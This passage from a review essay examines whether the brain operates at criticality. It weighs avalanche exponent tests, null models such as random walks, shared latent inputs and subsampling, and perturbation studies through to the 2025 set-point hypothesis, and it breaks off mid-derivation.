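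The plain walk doesn't fit the recordings, though. Its τ of 1.33 and α of 1.5 are lower than the values from both the slices and the anaesthetised rats. Its average excursion is also shaped like half an ellipse, which reaches 60 percent of its peak a tenth of the way through, compared with 36 percent for a parabola. The near-parabolas in Friedman's slices are therefore evidence against a plain walk, although their collapse onto a single curve is not.

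The exponent relation can hold even when avalanche sizes are measured incorrectly. Neural activity often stays above zero, so analysts define an avalanche as a period when activity exceeds some threshold. Some then measure its size as the whole area under the activity curve instead of only the area above the threshold, which adds the threshold times the duration to every size. Villegas and colleagues show that with a high threshold this added term dominates, making size nearly proportional to duration. Their pulled-back walk then gave τ = 3/2, α = 3/2 and γ = 1. These values satisfy the relation, but τ and γ are both wrong, and τ happens to equal the value for a critical branching process.

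### A network that fails the relation and then passes it

Touboul and Destexhe (2017), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, used a more realistic null model, a well-known simulated network by Nicolas Brunel. In this network, 80 percent of the neurons are excitatory and 20 percent are inhibitory. Each neuron receives connections from a random tenth of the others, plus random input from outside the network. A parameter g sets the strength of inhibition relative to excitation. At g = 5, with fairly weak outside input, the network produces irregular bursts separated by silence.

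This setting is well inside one regime of the model. Touboul and Destexhe checked this by giving the network a brief extra input. It returned to its usual bursts within about 2 milliseconds. Near a boundary between regimes, it took much longer to settle, as expected near a critical point.

The avalanches nevertheless had τ = 1.42 and α = 2.11, close to the 3/2 and 2 of a critical branching process. Both power laws passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and the average shapes collapsed well. Thirty other settings, drawn at random from the same regime, also gave clear power laws. The network failed only the exponent relation, which predicts γ = 2.64, whereas the measured value was 1.50.

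Touboul and Destexhe then removed the connections. They simulated 2,000 neurons that fired independently, at rates that rose and fell together following an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with negative values set to zero. This surrogate gave τ = 1.47 and α = 1.9, and its avalanche shapes collapsed too. But γ was again too low, at 1.4 where the relation predicts 1.9.

Their explanation for α is short enough to give here. Let x be the chance that no neuron fires in a given time bin, and suppose that the common rate changes slowly. An avalanche of T bins needs a silent bin, T active ones and another silent bin, which has probability x²(1 − x)^T. In a large population, x is the chance of one neuron's silence raised to a very high power, so even small changes in the common rate spread x over many orders of magnitude, with a density proportional to 1/x. Averaging over x gives

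∫₀¹ x(1 − x)^T dx = 1/((T + 1)(T + 2)),

which falls as T^(−2) for long avalanches. So α = 2, as in a critical branching process, although no neuron affects any other. The common rate is a latent variable, and the next section deals with such variables more generally.

| System | τ | α | γ predicted by the relation | γ measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical branching process | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
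| Random walk | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Walk with sizes measured from zero | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cultured slice, Friedman and colleagues | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.29 | 1.3 |
| Brunel network at g = 5 | 1.42 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 1.50 |
| Unconnected surrogate | 1.47 | 1.9 | 1.91 | 1.4 |

Neither of Touboul and Destexhe's models satisfied the exponent relation, so they proposed it as a possible way to tell critical systems from the kind they had simulated. According to Destexhe and Touboul, Fontenele and colleagues then cited this proposal to support their own use of the relation.

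Fontenele and colleagues fitted power laws from the smallest avalanche up to fixed cut-offs of 100 spikes and 25 time bins in five rats, and 40 spikes and 15 bins in the other three. In 2021 Destexhe and Touboul applied truncated fits of this kind to the Brunel network and the unconnected surrogate, trying many combinations of cut-offs. A power law fitted all 32,000 distributions better than a lognormal did, which was the check Fontenele and colleagues had used. Each model also satisfied the exponent relation, within statistical error, across a connected region of cut-offs.

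One reason non-critical systems can pass the exponent test is that the relation is a single equation, while the analyst chooses two cut-offs, one for sizes and one for durations. If changing the cut-offs can move the predicted γ from above the measured value to below it, the predicted and measured values will agree along a line of cut-off combinations, and statistical error widens that line into a region. Only a small shift is needed. Beggs points out that with τ and γ both at 1.5, the surrogate would satisfy the relation if α were 1.75 instead of 1.9.

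Destexhe and Touboul showed that satisfying the relation with truncated fits is not enough to call a system critical, but their result has limits. They judged agreement with a t-test on 14 simulations at a time, a number chosen to match the original study, and a sample that small can easily miss a real difference. They also did not sort the simulated activity by variability or repeat the analysis of slow fluctuations, so they did not reproduce the coincidence that was the most striking part of the rat results. Their earlier proposal concerned the largest avalanches in the limit of a very large network. They still expect their models to fail the test there, but experimenters rarely record enough large avalanches to apply it.

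Researchers still use the test. *Representational drift under spontaneous activity* (2025) calls a system critical or nearly critical if it shows the three power laws and the gap between the measured and predicted γ is close to zero. Published summaries can make the relation look more reliable than it is. When Tian and colleagues tabulated exponents from a collection of 45 observations in 30 studies, they kept only those that satisfied the relation, so the table cannot show how often recordings fail to satisfy it.

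### What random walks lack

Beggs responds to both the Brunel network and the random walk. Touboul and Destexhe had measured the entropy of the network's firing patterns, meaning how varied they are, and found no peak at a transition. Beggs objects that high entropy can be mere noise, and that mutual information is the better measure because it subtracts the variety that remains when the same stimulus is repeated.

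Beggs switched off the outside input, activated different numbers of neurons at one moment and recorded how many responded. At low g the activity grew and persisted, and at high g it died out quickly. Decay time peaked at g = 2.99 in a network of 8,000 neurons. Mutual information also peaked near there, and its peak moved toward g = 2.95 in larger networks.

Beggs varied a control parameter, measured the behaviour on both sides of the transition and repeated the test at several network sizes. This is good evidence that the undriven network has a transition and transmits information best close to it. But the result doesn't explain why avalanches look critical at g = 5, well away from the peak. Random outside input also lowered the mutual information in these simulations, and a living cortex always receives input.

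Beggs concedes that the random walk shows many signatures of criticality but argues that it lacks three features of living networks: collective interaction, information processing and long-range temporal correlations. If recordings show all three in living networks, a random walk cannot be the whole explanation.

Neurons in the brain transmit information to one another, but a connected network can do this without being critical. A peak in information transmission would be stronger evidence of criticality, and Beggs cites experiments in which drugs that alter synaptic transmission moved slices of cortex away from such a peak. Sipling and colleagues answer that such studies generally show high performance coinciding with power-law avalanches, and that this could also happen in a non-critical system with long-range correlations.

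The argument from temporal correlations is weaker than it looks. Beggs bases it on the Hurst exponent, H, which describes how a signal's standard deviation grows with the length of the recording. In a simulated walk, taking eight times as many steps made the standard deviation 2.9 times as large, so H was about 0.5, the value for a process with no memory. Beggs contrasts this with values of 0.55 to 0.85 in recordings of human brain waves.

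The comparison with the anaesthetised rats, however, is not like for like. Fontenele and colleagues used detrended fluctuation analysis, which turns the signal into a running total and measures how much that total fluctuates. A series of independent coin tosses scores 0.5 on this scale. A random walk is already a running total of coin tosses, so it scores 1.5, well above the 1 measured in the rats. Although the tosses are independent, the height of the walk, which stands for neural activity, changes slowly and has plenty of memory. A score of 1 still counts against a pure random walk, but much less against a walk with a pull towards its average, which scores 1.5 over short windows and 0.5 over long ones and so passes through 1 in between.

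Long-range correlations are not clear evidence of criticality either. Beggs notes that correlations in a critical branching process last only as long as its longest avalanche, and that models produce longer correlations when they include slow feedback that regulates activity. Beggs also allows that adding a feedback term might give random walks long-range correlations.

That leaves interaction, for which the recordings provide the strongest evidence. Picrotoxin, a drug that blocks inhibitory synapses, disrupted the power law in fresh slices, and activity moved back towards a power law after Beggs and Plenz washed the drug out. Drugs that block excitatory synapses disrupted power laws in cultures. Cultures receive no shared input from senses or other brain areas, so these results are strong evidence against the unconnected surrogate in cultures. The argument is weaker in a living animal, because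 a shared input would also reach the neurons through synapses, and a drug could block it along with the local connections.

Avalanches that depend on synapses are not necessarily critical, even in a dish. For example, the Brunel network at g = 5 also depends on its connections. Without them, its neurons would fire independently at a steady rate, and avalanche durations would follow an exponential distribution. Beggs makes a good case against random walks, but neither the drug experiments nor the temporal correlations rule out a connected network away from its critical point.

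Sipling and colleagues propose another such network. Firing uses up resources, such as chemical energy and the vesicles that hold neurotransmitter. Neurons recover these slowly, so the remaining resources act as a memory of recent activity. In their simulations, avalanches followed power laws while the time scale of the resources ranged from about 25 to about 82 in the model's units, and correlations extended across nearly the whole grid. They interpret this range as a distinct phase rather than the neighbourhood of a critical point. The model has both interactions and slow memory, so it would be hard to exclude for lacking either. It is less certain that the model lacks a critical point, because a single threshold can look like a broad range on a small grid. Larger grids would help settle this, since the range should narrow if there is only one threshold and stay wide if there is a phase.

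## How electrodes and shared inputs create signs of criticality

The tests so far treat electrodes that are active together as a sign that activity has spread from one to another. But electrodes can also be active together because neighbouring ones pick up the same neurons, or because unconnected neurons respond to the same input. Either effect can produce power laws in systems that are not critical. Recordings of single neurons can also hide a critical point, because they miss nearly all of the network.

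### Electrodes that pick up the same neurons

Power laws are common in field potentials but rare in the spikes of awake animals. In *Sampling effects and measurement overlap can bias the inference of neuronal avalanches*, Neto, Spitzner and Priesemann tested whether the recording method could explain this difference. They simulated 160,000 neurons on a flat sheet, each connected to about 1,000 neighbours. They set the network's branching ratio σ to 0, 0.9, 0.98 or 0.999 and adjusted the random outside input so that every neuron fired once per second on average. They could not set σ to exactly 1, because steady input would then make the activity grow without limit.

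They recorded the activity with a simulated 8 by 8 grid of electrodes. For spikes, each electrode recorded only the nearest neuron. For field potentials, each electrode added up the spikes of all the neurons, weighting each spike by 1/distance. They counted an event when this sum rose more than three standard deviations above its mean.

| σ | How long fluctuations last | Avalanches from spikes | Avalanches from field potentials |
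|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 ms | no power law | no power law |
| 0.9 | 19 ms | early drop | power law, τ near 1.5 |
| 0.98 | 98 ms | later drop | power law, τ near 1.5 |
| 0.999 | 1,600 ms | power law | power law, τ near 1.5 |

All four settings could be distinguished from the spikes, but the field potentials gave almost the same curve for the last three, even though fluctuations lasted about 80 times longer at σ = 0.999 than at 0.9.

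The main reason is that electrodes detect overlapping groups of neurons. The number of neurons in a thin ring around an electrode grows in proportion to the ring's radius. If each neuron's contribution falls as 1/distance, distant rings add as much to the signal as near ones, so neighbouring electrodes detect mostly the same neurons. A local burst can then push many electrodes over the threshold at once. At σ = 0, when the neurons fired independently, overlap still made the signals from adjacent electrodes correlated, but it did not produce a power law. A power law in field potentials is therefore still evidence that the neurons' activity is correlated, but it is weak evidence of how close σ is to 1.

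The distance between electrodes affected the curves more than σ did. With 4 ms bins and electrodes 0.1 mm apart, the size distribution had a peak near 64, the number of electrodes, which looks supercritical. At 0.25 mm it followed a power law up to the cut-off, and at 0.5 mm it dropped early, which looks subcritical. Wider bins merge avalanches and so compensate for wider spacing. The estimated branching ratio was 1 both at 0.25 mm with 4 ms bins and at 0.4 mm with 8 ms bins.

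This trade-off weakens one of the better arguments for criticality in the 2003 cultures, that τ stayed near 1.5 at wider electrode spacings. In the simulation, matching the bin width to the spacing can produce that exponent even at σ = 0.9.

In the cultures, τ was proportional to bin width raised to the power −0.16, and the simulation also reproduced this decline. At the cultures' electrode spacing of 0.2 mm, the simulated power was −0.11 for σ = 0.999, −0.13 for σ = 0.98 and −0.16 for σ = 0.9. The closest match, σ = 0.9, is clearly subcritical. It is not a measurement of σ in the cultures, however, because the result depends on how far away the electrodes are assumed to detect neurons.

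Neto and colleagues chose the 1/distance rule to show overlap at its strongest. When contributions fell as 1/distance², the three curves no longer coincided, though those for 0.98 and 0.999 were still hard to tell apart. Experimenters do not know how much their electrodes overlap. Field potentials can still reveal large changes in state, which would explain why drugs visibly alter avalanches in real recordings.

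### A hundred neurons out of millions

Spike recordings largely avoid overlap, but they subsample the network, covering perhaps a hundred neurons out of millions. When an avalanche passes through unrecorded neurons, the recording shows silence, so one avalanche looks like several. *Subsampling scaling* notes that this effect should be especially strong at criticality, where avalanches can span the whole system.

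Priesemann and colleagues simulated a critical network and found that subsampling broke up its avalanches, but this could not fully explain the spikes recorded in living animals. The distribution of avalanche sizes in the sampled network changed with bin width only up to a few milliseconds, whereas in the animals it kept changing from 0.5 to 128 ms. To match the animal data, they had to lower σ slightly and increase the outside input so that new avalanches began before old ones ended. The model best matched the rats, monkeys and cat when σ was about 0.98 to 0.99. At those values one spike leads to a cascade of 50 to 100 spikes on average, so in this account the brain is only slightly subcritical.

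They suggest that this state keeps most of the computational benefits of criticality and leaves a safety margin against runaway activity, which other researchers have linked to epilepsy. The avalanche data do not test either suggestion.

Their simulations also undermine direct estimates of σ, like the one from the 2003 cultures. With continuous outside input, the estimate was at or below 1 for narrow bins, at or above 1 for intermediate bins and close to 1 for wide ones, whatever the true value. An estimate near 1 is therefore weak evidence of criticality by itself. How the estimate changes with bin width is more informative, because it peaked at about 3 in the critical model but at only about 1.4 in the animals.

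Subsampling can also help the case for criticality. Fontenele and colleagues had measured exponents in anaesthetised rats, such as a γ of about 1.3 instead of 2, and concluded that the cortex is not near the transition of a branching process. Carvalho, Fontenele and colleagues (2021) showed in *Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations Experimentally Observed in the Brain* that this conclusion does not follow. They simulated a network of 100,000 neurons, four-fifths of them excitatory, whose transition occurs when inhibition is 1.5 times as strong as excitation. At the transition, the full network had the exponents of a critical branching process. When they sampled 100 neurons and applied the same analysis as for the rats, they got τ = 1.65, α = 1.87 and γ = 1.34, which satisfy the exponent relation. New recordings from five rats gave 1.54, 1.73 and 1.30.

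The model matched the rat data only when the relative strength of inhibition was between about 1.47 and 1.50. At 1.55, about 3 percent past the transition, the exponents no longer satisfied the relation. A simpler model gave similar results. These results answer the objection that the exponents measured in rats are wrong for a critical branching process. The narrow range is also evidence for criticality, but it comes from comparing different settings of only one kind of model. Another kind of model might match the data without being near a transition.

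The simulations also show that a critical network can fail the exponent test. With 1 ms bins, the network at its transition passed when Carvalho and colleagues sampled about 1 percent of its neurons, failed when they sampled about 10 percent, and passed again, with the true exponents, when they sampled all of them. If the brain is like this model, recording more neurons should at first make the test fail. Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation has difficulty with field potentials from turtle cortex, which have similar exponents even though subsampling should affect them less.

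### An input that many neurons share

Even perfect electrodes would still record correlations caused by a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences many neurons at once. This variable could be a stimulus, activity in another brain area or a slow change in alertness.

Suppose two neurons have no connection to each other. In each time bin, each fires with probability 0.02 when a shared input is weak and 0.2 when it is strong, and the input is strong half the time. For a given strength of input the neurons are independent, so they fire together with probability 0.02² = 0.0004 when the input is weak and 0.2² = 0.04 when it is strong, which averages to 0.0202. Overall each neuron fires with probability 0.11, so someone unaware of the input would expect them to fire together with probability 0.11² = 0.0121. They fire together two-thirds more often than that. The excess, 0.0081, equals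 the variance of the firing probability, so any shared input that varies produces such an excess.

The effect grows quickly with the number of neurons. If 100 neurons share this input, all of them are silent in about one bin in 15. If they fired independently with probability 0.11, that would happen in about one bin in 115,000. The shared input therefore creates both the bursts and the silences that researchers look for in an avalanche analysis.

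For N neurons, the variance of the number that fire is 0.0898N + 0.0081N². The first term comes from chance in each neuron's firing, and the second comes from the shared input. At N = 100, the second term is already nine times as large as the first. In most large systems the variance grows only in proportion to N, and physicists regard faster growth as a sign of a critical point. Here the variance grows faster than N even though the neurons do not interact.

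A related sign is a diverging specific heat, which for neurons measures how much the log-probabilities of firing patterns vary, relative to the number of neurons. *Signatures of criticality arise from random subsampling in simple population models* (Nonnenmacher, Behrens and colleagues, 2017) showed that analysing random subsets of neurons can produce this sign in models far simpler than a brain.

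### Zipf's law without tuning

Zipf's law is a power law in which a word's frequency in a text is roughly proportional to 1/rank, where the most common word has rank 1. For neurons, the equivalent of a word is the pattern of which neurons fire and which stay silent in one time bin. Recordings from the retina follow Zipf's law, and Mora and Bialek argued in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010) that the law is, in a precise sense, a signature of criticality.

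Under Zipf's law, halving the frequency doubles the rank. Rarer patterns are more numerous by just enough that the total probability of patterns between any frequency and half that frequency is always the same. Large systems rarely behave like this. If N neurons fire independently at fixed rates, nearly all the probability belongs to patterns whose log-frequencies lie within a range of about √N, while the logarithms of the ranks cover a far wider range, proportional to N. An ordinary physical system must be tuned to a critical point for its probability to spread over the whole range.

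*Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta, 2013) showed that a latent variable can spread pattern probabilities across the whole range without tuning. In the example above, with 100 neurons, a typical pattern has a probability of roughly 10^−5 when the input is weak and 10^−22 when it is strong. At each input strength, the probabilities span only a few factors of ten, so an input with only two strengths leaves a wide gap between the two ranges. An input that varies smoothly fills that gap.

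In their calculation for 100 independent units, Zipf's law held closely as the standard deviation of the latent variable rose from 1 to 100. It failed at 0.1, when the variable hardly affected the units. The law also appeared in simulations of 200 interacting units.

Schwab and colleagues also analysed a single neuron in a blowfly's visual system, treating its activity over 40 successive milliseconds as one pattern. The patterns closely followed Zipf's law, as did those of a simulated neuron that received the same moving stimulus and had a short recovery time after each spike. Zipf's law can therefore arise without a phase transition among many neurons.

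Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016) proposed a test in *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables* for whether a particular latent variable produces Zipf's law. If it does, the law should weaken or disappear in data where that variable has a single value. They recorded 30 cells from a mouse retina during repeated changes of light. The full data followed Zipf's law, but the patterns from any one moment after the light came on followed it much less closely.

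This check can fail, which makes the result from the retina more convincing. Antibody sequences in zebrafish also follow Zipf's law, and sequence length was the suspected latent variable. But length explained less than half the variance in log-frequency in 12 of 14 data sets, and sequences of a single length still followed the law, so some other mechanism must be at work.

*Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components* (Ngampruetikorn, Nemenman and Schwab, 2023) argues that a visible Zipf's law may even be better evidence for a shared input than for a critical point. In a magnet where every spin affects every other, the spins behave exactly like independent spins responding to one fluctuating field, except that they produce the field themselves. As the number of spins N grows, the variance of this field shrinks as 1/√N at the critical temperature and as 1/N away from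 it, while the variance of an outside input need not shrink at all. Typical critical models therefore fluctuate too little to produce a clear Zipf's law in realistic data.

By the same equivalence, a model of independent neurons with one shared latent variable can fit data from a critical network, because the network's own interactions can generate that variable. A good fit therefore does not show that the variable comes from outside the network.

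### Avalanches in neurons with no connections

Priesemann and Shriki (2018), in *Can a time varying external drive give rise to apparent criticality*, showed mathematically that independent neurons with a slowly varying common input can produce approximate power laws, with cut-offs like those in experiments, but not perfect ones. However, the avalanches from these neurons had a γ of 1, and those from Touboul and Destexhe's unconnected neurons also did not satisfy the exponent relation unless the fits used suitable cut-offs.

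Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg (2024), in *Neural criticality from effective latent variables*, found unconnected neurons that satisfy the relation. They simulated 1,024 neurons influenced by five latent variables, each drifting randomly around an average. In each time bin a neuron fires with probability

1/(1 + e^(b + x)),

where b makes firing rarer and x is a weighted sum of the latent variables, with random weights for each neuron. With b = 12, a neuron almost never fires unless the variables push it strongly. The avalanches had τ = 1.89 and α = 2.11, and the measured and predicted values of γ were both 1.24.

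The relation held over a wide range of settings, as long as the latent variables changed slowly. Five variables had to stay correlated for about 5,000 time bins, and a single variable for about 10,000, or 30 seconds with 3 ms bins. Morrell and colleagues suggest that this is because the combined strength of several variables changes more slowly than any one of them.

They then gave 128 neurons a single variable that stayed constant for 10,000 bins at a time, while varying b and the input strength. The relation held almost wherever avalanches occurred, with measured and predicted γ usually within 0.1 of each other. It failed when b was so low that activity never stopped, or when b was high and the input weak, so that all avalanches were small. In some settings only the rare large avalanches followed a power law, so an experimenter would need a very long recording to see it.

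The model does not fit every recording. Whenever its exponents satisfied the relation, γ was between about 1.1 and 1.3 and τ between 1.9 and about 2.5. These γ values agree with those measured in anaesthetised rats, but the rats' τ is only about 1.5. The model also cannot explain a γ of 2, which, as Carvalho and colleagues note, other researchers have found in zebrafish and awake primates.

In the simulations, some settings that produced avalanches led to activity that conveyed a lot of information about the latent variable, while others led to activity that conveyed little, so avalanches that satisfy the exponent relation are not a reliable sign of efficient information processing.

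### Separating shared input from interaction

In *Disentangling the critical signatures of neural activity*, Mariani, Nicoletti and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two sources of correlation in real data. They recorded field potentials from four anaesthetised rats, using an array of 55 rows of four electrodes that spanned the depth of the cortex. The avalanches satisfied the exponent relation, with a predicted γ of 1.47 and a measured γ of 1.46. The correlation length also grew in proportion to the size of the part of the array they analysed, as it would at a critical point.

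They then built a model in which a shared input changed the strength of the random noise in every unit. Even without interactions between units, the shared input produced power-law avalanches that roughly satisfied the relation (the measured γ was 1.21 and the predicted γ was 1.28), but the correlation length did not grow. When they added interactions fitted to the rats' correlations, the correlation length grew as in the data and the avalanche exponents barely changed.

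Their unconnected units also offer a comparison with the critical network that seemed to explain the anaesthetised rats.

| Source of avalanches | τ | α | γ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetised rats, Carvalho and colleagues | 1.54 | 1.73 | 1.30 |
| Network near its transition, 100 of 100,000 neurons sampled | 1.65 | 1.87 | 1.34 |
| Unconnected neurons, Morrell and colleagues | 1.89 | 2.11 | 1.24 |
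| Unconnected units, Mariani and colleagues | 1.60 | 1.77 | 1.21 |

Mariani and colleagues' unconnected units come closer to the rats' values of τ and α, while the network near its transition comes closer to their value of γ. We therefore cannot tell from these exponents which explanation is right, even though the network has to be within a few percent of its transition to match the rats.

The model assumes much of the separation between input and interaction, so that separation is less secure than it looks. The shared input changes only the size of each unit's fluctuations, so it cannot make two units rise and fall together. An input that raised every unit's activity at once would correlate them, as in the example of two neurons. Mariani and colleagues also chose the interactions to reproduce the measured correlations, so the model was bound to reproduce the growing correlation length.

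The growth is good evidence that correlations extend across the whole array, about 1.75 mm, but it cannot show whether they would keep growing in a larger array. Some of the correlations may come from the electrodes rather than the neurons, because the electrodes were only 0.032 mm apart, close enough to pick up many of the same neurons. The model has no separate term for this overlap, so any correlation it created would count as interaction.

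## Perturbation experiments and the state of the brain debate in 2026

Passive recordings leave several explanations open, because critical networks, shared inputs and overlapping electrodes can produce similar exponents. Experimenters can narrow these down by changing the network and seeing how it responds. If a network sits at a critical point, pushing it to either side should change its avalanches and reduce any benefit of criticality.

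### Drugs and dynamic range

Shew, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Neuronal Avalanches Imply Maximum Dynamic Range in Cortical Networks at Criticality*, ran this test on 16 cultures of rat cortex. They measured dynamic range, the range of stimulus strengths a network can distinguish. They recorded each culture's spontaneous activity for an hour, then gave it electric shocks of 6 to 200 microamps, 40 at each strength, and added up the field-potential peaks in the half-second after each shock. They did this both without drugs and with drugs that weaken either excitatory or inhibitory synapses.

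They also introduced a number, κ, to measure how far the avalanches were from critical. For each of ten sizes, they calculated the share of avalanches that would be smaller than that size under a power law with exponent 3/2, then subtracted the share they observed. κ is 1 plus the average of these differences. It is above 1 when large avalanches are more common than the power law predicts, and below 1 when small ones are.

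| Condition | Experiments | κ | Dynamic range (decibels) | Strongest usable current ÷ weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened excitation | 10 | 0.81 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| No drug | 28 | 1.14 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Weakened inhibition | 9 | 1.51 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The usable currents are those between the one that produced 10 percent of the full range of responses and the one that produced 90 percent. Cultures with weakened excitation hardly responded to weak shocks, while those with weakened inhibition responded close to the maximum even when the shocks were fairly weak.

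This is better evidence than a fitted exponent. The electrodes and the analysis stayed the same while the network changed, so the electrode layout cannot by itself explain the difference. The response to shocks was also measured separately from the spontaneous avalanches, so the prediction could have failed.

It is less clear that the peak lies at a critical point. On average, the cultures with weakened excitation were almost as close to κ = 1 as the untreated ones, yet their dynamic range was much lower. The case for a peak near κ = 1 therefore depends on the variation among individual experiments, which did show such a peak. Shew and colleagues found that κ closely tracked the true branching ratio, σ, in a simulated network, but there they could count every neuron. Neto and colleagues showed that with overlapping electrodes, a network with σ = 0.9 can produce nearly the same avalanche sizes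 as one with σ = 0.999.

A peak at intermediate excitability does not require a phase transition either. For example, suppose an amplifier multiplies the current by its gain, subtracts 20, and keeps the output between 0 and 180. With currents from 10 to 200, the ratio of strongest to weakest usable current is 1.7 at a gain of 0.2, 4.8 at a gain of 1 and 2.8 at a gain of 5. The ratio peaks because part of the response would need currents above 200 when the gain is low, and below 10 when it is high. Shew and colleagues checked that their peak survived when they left out the strongest shocks. A wider range of currents would be a better check, but they had limited the current to 200 microamps to avoid damaging the tissue.

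Responses to identical shocks also varied most near κ = 1, so a network there can handle a wider range of shock strengths but responds less consistently to any one of them.

In *Maximizing Sensory Dynamic Range by Tuning the Cortical State to Criticality*, Gautam, Hoang and colleagues (2015) extended the work to anaesthetised rats. They stimulated the rats' whiskers and found that dynamic range peaked at one point on a continuum from weakly to strongly correlated activity. The cortex often moved along this continuum without additional drugs, which makes their side effects a less likely explanation for the peak.

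### Recovery after losing sight in one eye

Zhengyu Ma, Keith Hengen and colleagues (2019) tested whether a living brain returns to criticality after a disturbance. They recorded spikes in the visual cortex of freely moving rats for nine days and blocked vision in one eye during that time. According to *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019), an account from Hengen's university, WashU, the signs of criticality had been steady in both light and darkness. Blocking the eye disrupted them more than a day before it affected the firing rates of individual neurons. The signs re-emerged about 24 hours later, and full recovery took 48 hours.

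A claim of self-tuning needs this kind of evidence. The eye was still blocked, so the recovery was not simply the return of the missing input. Average firing rates do not explain it either, because they changed on a different schedule.

But the experiment does not establish that the network returned to a critical point. Hengen called the exponent relation the only true signature of criticality and said all the group's measurements relied on it. Two years later, Destexhe and Touboul showed that non-critical systems can satisfy it. In Morrell and colleagues' simulations, whether unconnected neurons satisfy it depends on how strong and slow their shared input is, so a temporary change in alertness might also disrupt the relation.

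Hengen compares criticality to body temperature, which the body regulates without hitting an exact number. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that biology is too imprecise to stay at a critical point. But the body returns to 37°C after a fever even though no phase transition happens there, so a brain's return to a set point would not by itself show that the set point is critical.

*Sleep restores an optimal computational regime in cortical networks* reports that in rats recorded continuously for 10 to 14 days, normal waking experience gradually moved the cortex away from criticality, and sleep moved it back. This makes it more plausible that the brain regulates how close it is to criticality, but sleep also changes alertness and the input that neurons share, which might explain the result instead.

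### The set-point hypothesis

Hengen and Shew (2025), in *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, make the strongest current case for criticality. They argue that development, plasticity and other regulating processes steer the healthy brain towards criticality because computation works best there. Shew told Middlebrooks (2025), in *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition*, that they started with 3,000 papers and narrowed them to about 320 that report experimental evidence. Their meta-analysis covers 143 data sets from papers published between 2003 and 2024.

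Hengen and Shew attribute the long controversy to the width of the time bins, a methodological choice unrelated to the brain's dynamics. Narrow bins can hide slow, coordinated activity under the random timing of individual spikes. In recordings of up to 247 units in the motor cortex of awake mice, critical-looking dynamics emerged only as the bins got wider, and only in a few activity patterns shared by many neurons.

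That could explain why spikes in awake animals so often failed the earlier tests. But wide bins also strengthen the effect of a slow shared input. A neuron in the earlier example fires with probability 0.02 or 0.2, depending on a shared input. In one bin, chance contributes 0.0898 to the variance of its spike count and the input contributes 0.0081. If the input stays constant while ten bins are merged into one, chance's contribution rises tenfold to 0.898, but the input's rises a hundredfold to 0.81. The input's contribution is then 90 percent as large as chance's, up from 9 percent, even though the neuron has no connections. Showing that wide bins reveal criticality therefore requires a null model with the same bins and a slow input.

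Hengen's second explanation for negative results is that neuroscientists usually train animals on repetitive tasks. A rat pressing a lever for the 25,000th time needs only one stereotyped pattern of activity. Hengen says that the cortex then looks far from critical but returns to criticality as soon as the animal walks away. Hengen and Shew also expect criticality to provide no benefit on very simple tasks. Hengen adds that in simulated networks, criticality also did not help with tasks that were too hard for the network, and performance peaked at criticality only when the difficulty suited the network's size.

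These exceptions are plausible, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute. If closeness to criticality supports the hypothesis, and distance from criticality shows only that the task was simple, no recording can count against it unless researchers classify the task beforehand. But Hengen does say that finding children with higher IQs to be further from criticality would end the project.

Shew also rejects the idea that criticality is a single point. Thousands of parameters affect a brain, and many combinations of their values are critical. In a branching process, σ is the number of targets times the chance of activating each one, so 10 targets with a chance of 0.1 and 100 targets with a chance of 0.01 both give the critical value, σ = 1. But these critical combinations form a curve with no width, so changing either number alone makes the process no longer critical. Shew's description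 of a "large volume" of critical states is therefore accurate only if nearly critical states count. Shew argues that they should, because the benefits of criticality fade gradually with distance from it.

Evidence that illness moves the brain away from criticality is mixed. Hengen implies that it should when he calls criticality "the optimal computational state of the brain" in WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*. *Aberrant E-I Balance and Brain Criticality in Major Depressive Disorder* describes conflicting results from earlier studies of depression. Some found that patients were further from criticality than healthy people, while others found stronger long-range correlations in patients, which suggests they were closer. If the healthy brain is slightly subcritical, as Priesemann and colleagues concluded, moving closer to criticality could be harmful, but the brain's set-point would then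 be below the critical point rather than at it.

### Publication bias and shared methods

Pooling 143 data sets is a good way to find out why studies disagree, but a weaker way to find out whether the brain is critical, because a literature search finds only published results. Suppose that a non-critical recording passes a test for criticality 20 percent of the time, and that researchers publish every pass but only a quarter of the failures. Half of the published non-critical recordings would then have passed. Meta-analysts in medicine often look for this bias by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. That check is harder here, because a recording with fewer neurons can give a different exponent for purely technical reasons.

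Shared methods are a separate problem that a larger sample does not solve. If each measured exponent has a random error of 0.2, averaging 143 independent measurements reduces that error to about 0.02. But if the method also shifts every exponent by 0.1 in the same direction, the average is still wrong by 0.1. The measurements are not fully independent either, since a few groups have trained many of the field's researchers. Beggs and Shew, for example, both trained in Plenz's laboratory.

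The finding about bin width is less vulnerable to these problems than a count of positive results, because it compares studies with one another. It could still mislead if some researchers chose their bin widths after seeing which ones gave a power law. Re-analysing the original recordings with bin widths fixed in advance would address this, especially if recordings from simulated non-critical networks were analysed the same way. *Power Laws in Empirical Eigenvalue Spectra* (April 2026) recommends much of this for a related kind of analysis, including reproducible cut-offs and a benchmark of simulated neurons driven by latent variables.

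### Slow resources instead of a critical point

Shew argues from theory, independently of the meta-analysis, that a network can generate patterns lasting seconds by itself only if it is close to criticality. The argument excludes patterns driven by a slow outside input, which can trivially make neural activity slow. The network with slowly recovering resources that Sipling and colleagues propose would be a counterexample.

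Their model has two coupled equations, one for how fast activity changes and one for how fast the resources available to the neurons change. Both rates depend on the current activity and resources. The second rate is divided by a large number, the ratio of the slow time scale to the fast one, so resources change much more slowly than activity.

A simplified version shows why slow resources act as a memory. Suppose that activity A uses up resources at a rate uA, and that any shortfall recovers over a time m. The shortfall at time t is then

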